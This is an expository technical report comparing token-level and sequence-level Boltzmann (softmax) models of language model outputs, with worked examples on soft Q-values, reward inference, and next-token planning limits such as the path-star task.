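# Token-level and sequence-level Boltzmann readings of language model policies

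## What a Boltzmann model is, and two ways to apply it to text

A Boltzmann model predicts choices by giving each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are more likely but worse ones are still possible. Economists and psychologists use it to describe people who usually but not always pick what they prefer. Researchers who train language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use it to infer the values behind human judgments. Language models themselves use the same formula to turn scores into probabilities for the next piece of text.

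That piece is a token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A response can contain thousands of tokens, so there are two natural ways to apply the rule. On the token-level reading, a language model makes one Boltzmann choice per position, from a vocabulary of tokens. On the sequence-level reading, it makes one Boltzmann choice per prompt, from all possible complete responses. The two readings don't always describe the same probabilities, and someone inferring from a text what its writer valued can get different answers from each.

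### The choice rule

Suppose a person faces a set $C$ of options. The Boltzmann model gives option $o$ the probability

$$P(o \mid C) = \frac{\exp(v(o)/\tau)}{\sum_{o' \in C} \exp(v(o')/\tau)}$$

Here $v(o)$ is the option's value, $\tau$ is the temperature and $C$ is the choice set. The sum in the denominator is the partition function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Many papers write $\beta$ for $1/\tau$ and call it the rationality parameter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that raising $\beta$ from zero to infinity moves the chooser from picking completely at random to always picking the best option.

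Choice probabilities can change considerably with $\tau$ and $C$, even when the value of each option stays fixed. If an apple is worth 1 and a biscuit is worth 0, the probability of choosing the apple at $\tau = 1$ is $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. It rises to 88% at $\tau = 0.5$ and falls to 62% at $\tau = 2$. Adding a second biscuit, also worth 0, to $C$ at $\tau = 1$ lowers the apple's probability from 73% to $e/(e+2)$, or 58%.

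An observer who infers values from choices also has to assume a temperature and a choice set, and the result depends on both. Someone who sees the apple chosen 73% of the time will infer that it is worth 1 more than the biscuit if they assume a temperature of 1, and 2 more if they assume a temperature of 2. Someone who sees the apple chosen 58% of the time over two biscuits, but counts the biscuits as one option, will infer a gap of only 0.31 at a temperature of 1.

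### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. In the example above, the odds of the apple against any single biscuit are 2.72 to 1 with or without the second biscuit. This principle leads to a rule in which each option has a positive weight and its probability is its share of the total weight. Writing each weight as the exponential of a value gives the Boltzmann form. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that economists call this the multinomial logit model and that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists call it "softmax", which is also its name in machine learning.

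Luce's rule can also be derived by assuming that a person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors are independent draws from the double exponential distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape, the choices follow Luce's rule exactly. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that no other distribution of independent, identically distributed errors gives this result once people choose among three options as well as two. Yellott also gave an example in which duplicates are harmless. If someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk is instead offered $k$ identical cups of each, the total probability of choosing coffee stays the same under the Boltzmann model.

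The Boltzmann model can predict choices badly when some options have more near-duplicates than others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested this on people choosing routes around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw a grid with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicts that the left share should fall to 23%, but it was 41%. Only 37 people saw the second grid, so the exact figure deserves little weight, though the direction fits common sense. People group similar options, while the Boltzmann model counts each one separately. The model has the same weakness when applied to text, which is full of near-duplicates such as different phrasings of one answer.

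*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) extended the Boltzmann model from single choices to sequences of choices. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, in this case the driving of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, recorded by GPS over 100,000 miles. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average use of motorways, left turns and so on. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the data require. On a road network, where each turn always leads to the same road, this makes the probability of a whole route proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

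### Why preference learners use it

The Boltzmann model is appealing largely because one formula covers many kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a researcher can treat very different human behaviours as Boltzmann choices by changing only the choice set and how its options map onto what a robot does. When a person compares two behaviours, the set contains those two. When they demonstrate a task, it contains every behaviour they could have demonstrated. When they hit the off switch, the options are switching the robot off and leaving it alone. The two-option case is called the Bradley–Terry model and is the usual way to learn from people's comparisons of chatbot responses. Jeon and colleagues also justified the Boltzmann model on the grounds that, among all choosers whose average result falls short of the best by a given margin,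 the Boltzmann chooser has maximum entropy.

Either of the observer's assumptions can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates a mistake about the choice set with a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, bigger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations with randomly generated choice sets, the median loss from such mistakes was zero, since the robot often ended up with the same plan, but some losses were very large. In the most extreme case, the robot concludes that the human chose the worst available option and learns the opposite of the true reward.

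*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods hold the temperature $\beta$ fixed. This matters more because overestimating $\beta$, which means treating people as more reliable than they are, harms the inferred reward more than underestimating it, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found. No temperature can fully repair the model of a person as a good optimiser plus noise, because people also err systematically. This is a large part of why *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for alternatives.

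### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes in the text so far and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by applying the Boltzmann rule with logits in place of values. The "temperature" setting that many chatbot interfaces offer to programmers is the $\tau$ in the formula, which divides every logit before the exponentials are taken. A program draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws the end-of-sequence token, which marks the response as complete, or when the text reaches a length limit.

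The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$, the policy, stands for the model's probabilities. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the prompt "The color of the sky", which a model continues with "is" and then "blue". With invented numbers, if "is" has probability 0.8, "blue" has probability 0.5 after "is", and the end marker has probability 0.9 after "blue", the response "is blue" has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Each factor is conditional on the tokens already there.

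### Many small decisions, or one large one

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, typically represents step-by-step problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for what state comes next, and a reward for each action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the version for text, which this report calls the token decision process. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the text gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic. After the end-of-sequence token, the process enters a final state that yields no further reward.

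A reward is a number $r(s_t, y_t)$ attached to adding token $y_t$ to text $s_t$. The return is the sum of these rewards along a complete response. Han and Hu, like many others, put the whole reward on the end-of-sequence token and zero everywhere else, so the return is one score for the finished text. The format also allows rewards at any position and a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards, but the usual choice for text is no discount. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is then exactly as good as a correct answer of 300.

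The format does not supply the reward. Unlike a board game, which has a winner, an essay or a piece of advice has no built-in score, so Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process with its reward function missing. Someone has to construct one from data, such as people's comparisons of responses or examples of good writing.

Training against such a reward usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a fixed model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), this is typically the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that raises the likelihood of demonstration responses token by token. The penalty has a neat effect on the ideal result of training. Write $R(x,y)$ for the return of response $y$. Over all possible distributions, the best trade-off between return and penalty is

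$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(R(x,y)/\tau)$$

with the strength of the penalty acting as the temperature. This is a Boltzmann model over whole responses, in which a response's value is its return plus $\tau$ times its log-probability under the reference policy.

That formula has no terms for individual tokens, so it fits a simpler format, the contextual bandit. In this format, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a player sees some context, pulls one arm, collects a payoff and is done. For text, the prompt is the context and each complete response is an arm. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q* that classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains chatbots on human judgments, mixes the two formats. It learns the reward from comparisons of whole responses, as in a bandit, and then optimises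 the model token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, which updates the model per token, from RLHF, which tunes it at the level of the response.

### The two readings side by side

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) write both readings in matching notation in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. In the version below, $q(s,a)$ is a local score for token $a$ after text $s$, and $R(x,y)$ is a global score for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

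| | Token-level reading | Sequence-level reading |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set | $\mathcal{A}$: the vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token | $\mathcal{Y}$: all complete responses up to a maximum length |
| Probability | $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(q(s,a)/\tau)\,/\,Z(s)$ | $p(y \mid x) = \exp(R(x,y)/\tau)\,/\,Z(x)$ |
| Partition function | $Z(s) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \exp(q(s,a)/\tau)$ | $Z(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \exp(R(x,y)/\tau)$ |
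| How many sums | one for every partial text | one for every prompt |

$Z(x)$ has far more terms than $Z(s)$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a computer can calculate $Z(s)$ almost instantly, but there are about $10^{45}$ strings of just ten tokens, so nobody computes $Z(x)$ directly for a real model. Sampling directly from the sequence-level formula is hard for the same reason, and Blondel and colleagues note that it typically requires slow, approximate methods. Generating text one token at a time avoids this problem.

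The denominators also differ in whether they depend on the response. If we multiply the token probabilities along a response, the numerator is the exponential of the summed scores, as in the sequence-level formula. But the denominator is a product of $Z(s)$ terms, one for each partial text along the way, and two responses to the same prompt pass through different partial texts. In the sequence-level formula, every response to a prompt shares a single $Z(x)$. So one cannot in general treat the sum of a model's logits as the return.

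For text, whether the token-level and sequence-level models agree depends on what the token scores represent. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the issue with three equally good routes from A to B, where one road leads straight there and another forks later into two. A Boltzmann choice among whole routes gives each a third. A Boltzmann choice at each junction, with every turn scored by the best route still open after it, gives the direct road 50% and the other two routes 25% each. On the taxi data, the whole-route model did somewhat better. Its top prediction overlapped at least 90% with the real route on 53% of held-out trips, against 50% for the junction-by-junction model. The two models agree if each turn is instead scored by its soft value, which also reflects how many good routes remain.

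The choice of reading also affects what a reader of human text can infer. If a writer put "blue" after "the color of the sky is", the token-level observer compares "blue" with every other word that could have gone there, while the sequence-level observer compares the finished sentence with every other finished sentence. As with the apple and the biscuits, the two observers can infer different values from the same evidence because their choice sets differ. The readings also differ in how they assign credit. When a person approves of a 500-token answer, the sequence-level reading needs only one number for the whole answer. A token-level reward has to divide that number among the 500 tokens, and the approval alone does not show how much each one contributed.

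## How a softmax over whole responses becomes a softmax over tokens

Blondel and colleagues show how to convert any Boltzmann model over whole responses into an equivalent model that picks one token at a time. They set each token's logit to its soft Q-value, which is the token's immediate reward plus the soft value of the text it leads to. The soft value is a single number that summarizes all the responses still possible from that text. The resulting model produces each response with exactly the probability that the sequence-level formula assigns to it.

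### A prompt with four possible responses

Suppose a prompt allows only four responses. One consists of the token A and has a return of 2. The other three consist of the token B followed by c, d or e, and each has a return of 1. At a temperature of 1, the sequence-level reading gives each response a weight of $e$ to the power of its return, which is 7.39 for the A response and 2.72 for each B response. The weights add up to 15.54, so the A response has probability 0.475 and each B response has probability 0.175.

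A language model has to pick A or B first. To match these probabilities, it must pick B 52.5% of the time because more responses start with B, even though each of them is worse than the one that starts with A.

We can get logits that achieve this by taking the logarithm of each token's total weight, which gives $\log 7.39 = 2$ for A and $\log(3 \times 2.72) = 2.10$ for B. A softmax over these logits gives A a probability of 0.475. The logits are the tokens' soft Q-values.

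### Working backwards from the last token

By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over responses, including a Boltzmann one, is a product of token probabilities. Each token's probability is the total probability of the responses that begin with the text up to and including that token, divided by the total for the responses that begin with the text before it. In the example, the probability of c after B is 0.175/0.525, or one third.

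For a Boltzmann model over responses, these sums have a simple form. Write the return as a sum of token rewards, $R(x,y) = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t-1$ tokens of the response. This excludes nothing, since the whole return can sit on the last token. If all responses have $T$ tokens, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(s_1,y_1) + \dots + r(s_T,y_T)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

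Now add up this probability over every possible last token. Only the last reward varies, so the probability of the first $T-1$ tokens is

$$p(y_{<T} \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(s_1,y_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},y_{T-1})\big)}{Z(x)} \sum_{a} \exp r(s_T,a)$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of the last token:

$$\pi(y_T \mid s_T) = \frac{\exp r(s_T,y_T)}{\sum_a \exp r(s_T,a)}$$

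The earlier rewards and $Z(x)$ cancel because they contribute the same factor to the weight of every possible last token. The last token's logit is therefore just its reward.

The next step back is similar. Let $V(s_T)$ be the logarithm of the sum over last tokens. The probability of the first $T-1$ tokens then has the same form as the original formula, except that the reward of token $T-1$ now has $V(s_T)$ added to it. Repeating the two operations gives that token a logit of $r(s_{T-1},y_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$, and so on back to the first token. Writing $s'$ for the text $s$ with token $a$ appended, the rule is

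$$q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is the end-of-sequence token} \\ r(s,a) + V(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp q(s,a)$$

The second formula is a log-sum-exp, a soft version of the maximum. It equals the option's value when there is only one option and exceeds the largest value when there are several. The gap is widest when many options are about equally good. For example, three options worth 1 each have a log-sum-exp of $1 + \log 3$, or about 2.10.

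The calculation below for the example runs backward from the ends of the responses to the prompt. The reward is the response's return at its end-of-sequence token and zero at every other token.

| Text so far | Soft Q-values of the next tokens | Soft value of the text |
|---|---|---|
| prompt, B, then c, d or e | end: 1 | 1 |
| prompt, B | c: 1, d: 1, e: 1 | 2.10 |
| prompt, A | end: 2 | 2 |
| prompt | A: 2, B: 2.10 | 2.74 |

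The soft value of the prompt, 2.74, is the logarithm of 15.54, the partition function over whole responses. In general, $V(x) = \log Z(x)$. The same rule works for responses of different lengths, as long as the end-of-sequence token is the only option at some maximum length. Without such a limit, some probability could go to texts that never finish.

### Why the product telescopes

Running the calculation forwards confirms that the token probabilities multiply to the right answer. Since $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, each token has probability $\exp(q(s,a) - V(s))$. Take a response of $n$ tokens and replace each $q$ with the reward plus the next soft value. The logarithm of the response's probability is then

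$$[r(s_1,y_1) + V(s_2) - V(s_1)] + [r(s_2,y_2) + V(s_3) - V(s_2)] + \dots + [r(s_n,y_n) - V(s_n)]$$

Every soft value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave $R(x,y) - V(x)$. Exponentiating this gives $\exp(R(x,y))/Z(x)$, the softmax over whole responses. For the response "B c", the three brackets are 2.10 − 2.74, 1 − 2.10, and 1 − 1. They add up to −1.74, and $e^{-1.74}$ is 0.175, as before.

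The token-level denominators still differ between responses, but this no longer causes a mismatch because each logit contains the soft value that the next token's denominator cancels.

### From logits back to rewards

Solving the same equation for the reward gives the inverse, $r(s,a) = q(s,a) - V(s')$, with $r = q$ for the end-of-sequence token. In the example, B has a logit of 2.10 and leads to a text with a soft value of 2.10, so B's reward is zero. The inverse also recovers the reward of 2 for the end-of-sequence token after A. Each set of token rewards thus corresponds to exactly one set of logits.

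The example also shows why the sum of the raw logits is not the return. For the A response the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and for "B c" it is 2.10 + 1 + 1 = 4.10, so the worse response appears better. Each logit already accounts for later rewards, so the sum counts them again.

The probabilities at a position don't determine the logits, because adding the same number to every logit there leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is one reason many token rewards can fit the same behaviour. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) used this freedom to define an energy, a score that is lower for more probable outputs, within an ordinary language model.

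The conversion also covers models trained with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Blondel and colleagues treat the reference policy's log-probability for each token as part of that token's reward. If $q$ now stands for the part of the logit that training adds, the soft value becomes

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp q(s,a)$$

This is a weighted average inside a logarithm, so having three continuations doesn't by itself give B an advantage. Suppose the reference policy picks A or B with equal probability and, after B, picks c, d or e with equal probability. The soft value after B falls from 2.10 to 1, and at a penalty strength of 1 the trained model picks A 73% of the time. B's advantage in the original example came from weighting all four responses equally before taking their returns into account.

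### The soft Bellman equation on a tree

The equation for $q$ is well known in reinforcement learning. The ordinary Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, where a state is worth as much as its best action. The soft Bellman equation replaces "best" with a log-sum-exp. It describes the best policy for an agent that collects reward and also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random:

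$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E} \sum_t \big[ r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \big]$$

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had also treated language models as policies. Blondel and colleagues add a derivation of the soft Bellman equation for text from the chain rule alone, without assuming any maximisation.

The usual version of the equation includes a discount factor because many decision processes contain loops. For example, a state might have two actions with zero reward, one that ends the process and one that returns to the same state. Without a discount, the state's soft value would have to satisfy $V = \log(1 + e^V)$, which is impossible because the right-hand side always exceeds $V$. With a discount of 0.9, the equation becomes $V = \log(1 + e^{0.9V})$, which has a solution near 1.8. In general, a discount guarantees that exactly one solution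 exists and that repeatedly updating a guess will approach it.

Generation never returns to an earlier state, because each token makes the text longer, and a maximum length ensures that it ends. One pass from the ends of the responses back to the prompt therefore gives every soft value exactly, without a discount factor or an initial guess.

The possible texts also form a tree, because each has only one predecessor. For example, "the old dog" can come only from "the old". If a model conditioned only on the last word, "the old dog" and "my old dog" would lead to the same state, and a computer could calculate its value once and use it for both. Modern language models condition on everything in a long context window, so the two texts are different states with different soft values. Because each state needs its own calculation, computing the soft values exactly is infeasible in practice, though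 possible in principle.

### What the conversion costs

For a response of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, computing rewards from logits takes one sum over the vocabulary at each position, or about $K \times T$ operations, and a computer can do all the positions at once. Computing logits from rewards requires visiting every possible continuation, so the number of operations grows as $K^T$. With a vocabulary of 8 tokens and a response length of 4, the first computation takes about 32 operations and the second about 4,096. At a length of 8, they take about 64 and nearly 17 million.

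Logits therefore cannot be calculated directly from a real reward model, so reinforcement learning approximates them instead. Blondel and colleagues point out that maximising expected return minus the usual penalty is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the token-level model to the ideal distribution over whole responses. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same response, and is zero when they are identical. The paper describes this training as distillation, in which a model that people can sample from is fitted to one they can only write down.

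### Likelihood training reaches the same minimum at both levels

Training on example responses does not require the computationally intensive conversion from token rewards to logits. One could fit a function $R(x,y)$ by maximizing the probability of the examples under the sequence-level formula, or fit token logits by maximizing the probability of each next token. Blondel and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable average loss is the same in both cases, and that converting the best token rewards gives the best logits. This is because each set of token rewards has a set of logits that produces the same distribution over responses, and the loss depends only on that distribution.

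The result applies to teacher forcing, the standard training method in which a model predicts each token of an example from the true tokens before it. Suppose the training data contain the four responses above in the proportions 0.475, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.175. A model that learns the right frequencies for the first token will pick B 52.5% of the time. This probability reflects the number of responses that begin with B, even though no one counted them.

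Blondel and colleagues tested this on two artificial languages small enough to list every sequence. One had 8 tokens and sequences of length 4 (4,096 sequences), and the other had 4 tokens and sequences of length 8 (65,536 sequences). They trained pairs of small Transformers with 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. In each pair, one network read complete sequences in both directions and scored them, while the other read from left to right and predicted tokens. Both kinds reached the same minimum loss. Their losses also stayed close throughout training, which does not follow from the proof. Comparing the trained logits with those converted from the best whole-sequence scores also supported the formula. The experiments are a good check on the algebra, but training was unusually easy because the researchers computed the loss over all possible sequences instead of a sample.

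Real logits will always differ somewhat from the correct soft Q-values. If every logit is within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value, the KL divergence between the token-level model and the intended distribution over responses is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum response length. This is because logit errors of up to $\varepsilon$ contribute at most $2\varepsilon$ to the divergence at each position, and there are at most $T$ positions.

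This bound is weak for long responses. With 500 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, it allows a KL divergence of 10, so the two distributions' probabilities for a typical response could differ by a factor of 22,000. The bound is a worst case because it uses the largest error after any possible text, however unlikely. In some of the tests, where almost all the probability was on one sequence, the KL divergence fell to zero even though the logits never converged. Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that some left-to-right Transformer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired, though its internal representations may have to grow with the vocabulary, and training may not find it.

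### Is next-token training short-sighted?

In a plain-language summary for ICML, Blondel and colleagues explain that a model that learns to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response. This claim assumes perfect prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had already argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor, even for an easy task. They accept that the chain rule guarantees that a suitable predictor exists for any distribution over text, but they question whether training will find it.

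Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for cases where the model never learns to plan. These differ from the common complaint that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token response has an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard this as a failure to carry out a plan, which a program might fix by checking the text and backtracking.

In the path-star task, several separate paths lead out from a central start node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the start node and a goal at the end of one path. The model must write the path from the start to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has only one onward connection. An easy solution is to trace the path backwards from the goal.

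Teacher forcing makes this solution hard to learn. During training the model receives the correct earlier nodes as input, so it can predict each later node by looking up the connection from the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the first node still provides a training signal for tracing a whole path, and predicting that node correctly requires every step of the backward search to work. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the time needed to learn such a procedure can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

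In the experiments, Transformers and Mamba networks fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs with the same layout, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would. Given a random first node, they nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it was the wrong one. Writing the path in reverse order made the task much easier, and even models trained from scratch could solve it. Hiding the correct earlier nodes during training also worked on some of the simpler graphs, though in most cases the models failed to fit even the training data.

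The soft value explains why the first node is hard to choose. If only the correct path has a high return, a first node should get a high logit only when its path ends at the goal. Nothing about the node itself shows this, so the logit has to depend entirely on a prediction of where the path ends. The trained models had learned to follow paths but could not make that prediction.

Blondel and colleagues reply that a model at the true minimum of the next-token objective does look ahead, so the problem must lie in reaching the minimum. They are right that the failed models were not at the minimum, since a model that guesses among five first nodes has an avoidable loss of $\log 5$, or 1.61, on each new graph. But those models had already fitted their training data perfectly. The proof concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, while real training uses a sample, and a model that fits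 200,000 graphs perfectly may still fail on new ones. The two papers are compatible because the proof describes the best possible model, while the failures occurred in models that training produced.

Later work suggests that the failure depends heavily on how the task is set up. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure, and none of its 11 training runs succeeded for any number of paths from two to five. Asking for only the first node did not help, so the later nodes were not simply distracting the model. But when the prompt kept each path's connections together in order and stated the goal before the graph, all 11 runs succeeded for every number of paths, still with teacher forcing. This version is easier because the order of the connections gives away most of the path. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision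 Adulteration* (2025) showed that left-to-right models can learn the task if the training data preserve information about the intermediate steps, and concluded that this eases concerns about next-token prediction and planning.

Other researchers have changed the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% success on all the path-star graphs it tested for models trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Training models to predict several tokens at once is less reliable. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model trained this way failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens scored perfectly. Next-token training can therefore leave a model without a forecast that another objective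 would have taught it, though it does not always do so. The evidence comes mostly from small models trained on a single puzzle, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens in large models trained on varied text.

### How hard the forecast can be

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence holds "in function space", where the model can assign any number to any text, whereas a real network has limited parameters and has to generalise. The token-level model also has a harder task. A network that scores whole responses can process each one in both directions, but a token's logit has to combine the local reward with a forecast over all possible continuations, using only the text so far. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much harder the token-level task is to learn.

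No token-by-token model of reasonable size can match certain distributions over whole responses. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs distributions in which scoring a finished string is easy but calculating the probability of the next symbol is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. With a logic puzzle, for example, checking a proposed solution is quick, but the right probability for the next symbol can depend on whether any solution exists. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the number of parameters needed to fit these distributions grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves, assuming P ≠ NP, that after filtering a language model's outputs with an easily checked rule, there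 may be no efficient token-by-token model that produces exactly the texts that pass.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a more familiar example, a prompt that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can generate sentences like this by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that completes the prompt from left to right has to factor the number, and it will fail if the number is large enough.

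These are worst cases. Cao and Vempala also prove a more encouraging result for recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. If training finds the lowest next-token loss for a network of a suitable size, no test of limited size can reliably tell the next $k$ tokens of its output from real text. The required network size grows only polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on document length, though the bound on running time is exponential in $k$. The theorem assumes that training succeeds, an assumption that Bachmann and Nagarajan question.

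A model can make the forecast easier by writing out its reasoning before it answers. On the path-star task, it would help to trace the path backwards from the goal, but Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their training data never included this backward path before the first node. Lin and colleagues show that models with hidden intermediate steps can represent distributions that ordinary token-by-token models of reasonable size cannot. However, the probability of a given answer then becomes hard to calculate, because it requires summing the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to that answer.

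## When the two readings give different probabilities

A softmax over tokens matches a softmax over whole responses only if each token's logit is its soft Q-value at the temperature in use. The token-level and sequence-level probabilities can differ if a chooser judges each token by its single best continuation, if a programmer lowers the temperature at every token without recalculating the soft values, or if the model cannot represent the correct logits.

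The prompt with four possible responses shows how much the two readings can differ. The token A leads to one response with a return of 2, and B leads to three responses with a return of 1 each. The table gives the probability of picking A first. The exponent $\alpha$ is the inverse temperature, $1/\tau$.

| Rule | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
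| Softmax over hard Q-values at each token | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1 |
| Softmax over whole responses | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.948 | 1 |
| Softmax at each token over the soft Q-values from $\alpha = 1$ | 0.475 | 0.451 | 0.403 | 0 |

### Judging a token by its best continuation

A token's hard Q-value is its immediate reward plus the return of the best continuation. A's hard Q-value is 2 and B's is 1, so at a temperature of 1 a Boltzmann policy over hard Q-values picks A 73.1% of the time. A Boltzmann policy over soft Q-values picks A only 47.5% of the time, because B's soft Q-value is 2.10 and A's is still 2.

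In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) modeled an expert whose goals a program tries to infer. They gave each action a probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the hard Q-value and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The expert tries to maximize reward but sometimes makes mistakes. The model is slightly inconsistent because $Q^*$ assumes perfect choices from the next step on, even though the expert will probably make mistakes again.

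In tests on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, this model recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier method that assumed an infallible expert. The experts were simulated agents that either learned by trial and error or planned a limited number of steps ahead, so the results don't show whether hard or soft Q-values describe people better.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats the two rules as separate models of behaviour. It calls agents that apply a softmax to hard Q-values "Boltzmann-rational" and says that those that apply it to soft Q-values maximise causal entropy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an agent maximising causal entropy may take suboptimal actions with high probability. In the example, such an agent picks the suboptimal action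 B 52.5% of the time. A softmax over hard Q-values cannot produce this result because it always gives the highest probability to the action with the best achievable return.

The two rules differ because soft values include a bonus for variety. The soft value of a text is the expected return of continuing from it plus a bonus equal to the temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of the continuations, which measures how spread out their probabilities are. After B, the expected return is 1 and the entropy is $\log 3$, or 1.10, so B's soft Q-value is $1 + 1.10\tau$. As the temperature falls, the bonus vanishes, so the first two rows of the table converge. The two rules also agree if the bonus is the same for every token. For example, if A led to three responses with a return of 2 each, both rules would pick A 73.1% of the time at a temperature of 1.

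### Whether the number of continuations should matter

Counting continuations makes sense when they are real alternatives. Suppose someone asks for a book recommendation, and the writer knows one excellent biography and three slightly less good novels. If the writer's enthusiasm for each book varies independently from day to day, the writer will often like one of the novels best. This is the situation in which random errors lead to the Boltzmann model. With the returns from the example and double exponential errors, the writer recommends a novel 52.5% of the time.

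The argument is much weaker for paraphrases. Suppose A is the answer "Yes", and the other responses are "No, sorry", "No, it isn't" and "No, it's closed". A writer who overrates one of the negative answers will probably overrate all three, so the errors are not independent. If the errors are identical, the three wordings act as a single option and the probability of "Yes" returns to 73.1%. In the experiment by Bobu and colleagues, similar routes acted more like a single option in people's choices than the Boltzmann model predicts. That is some reason to expect the same of writers, though the participants were choosing paths on a grid rather than words.

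Hard Q-values remove the effect of paraphrases only when the paraphrases begin with the same token. If the negative answers are "No", "Nope" and "Sorry, no", the four possible first tokens have hard Q-values of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the probability of "Yes" is again 47.5%. With hard Q-values, rewording the answers can therefore change how often a writer says yes, even if every return stays the same. A softmax over whole responses gives 47.5% in both cases because it doesn't depend on which responses share a first token.

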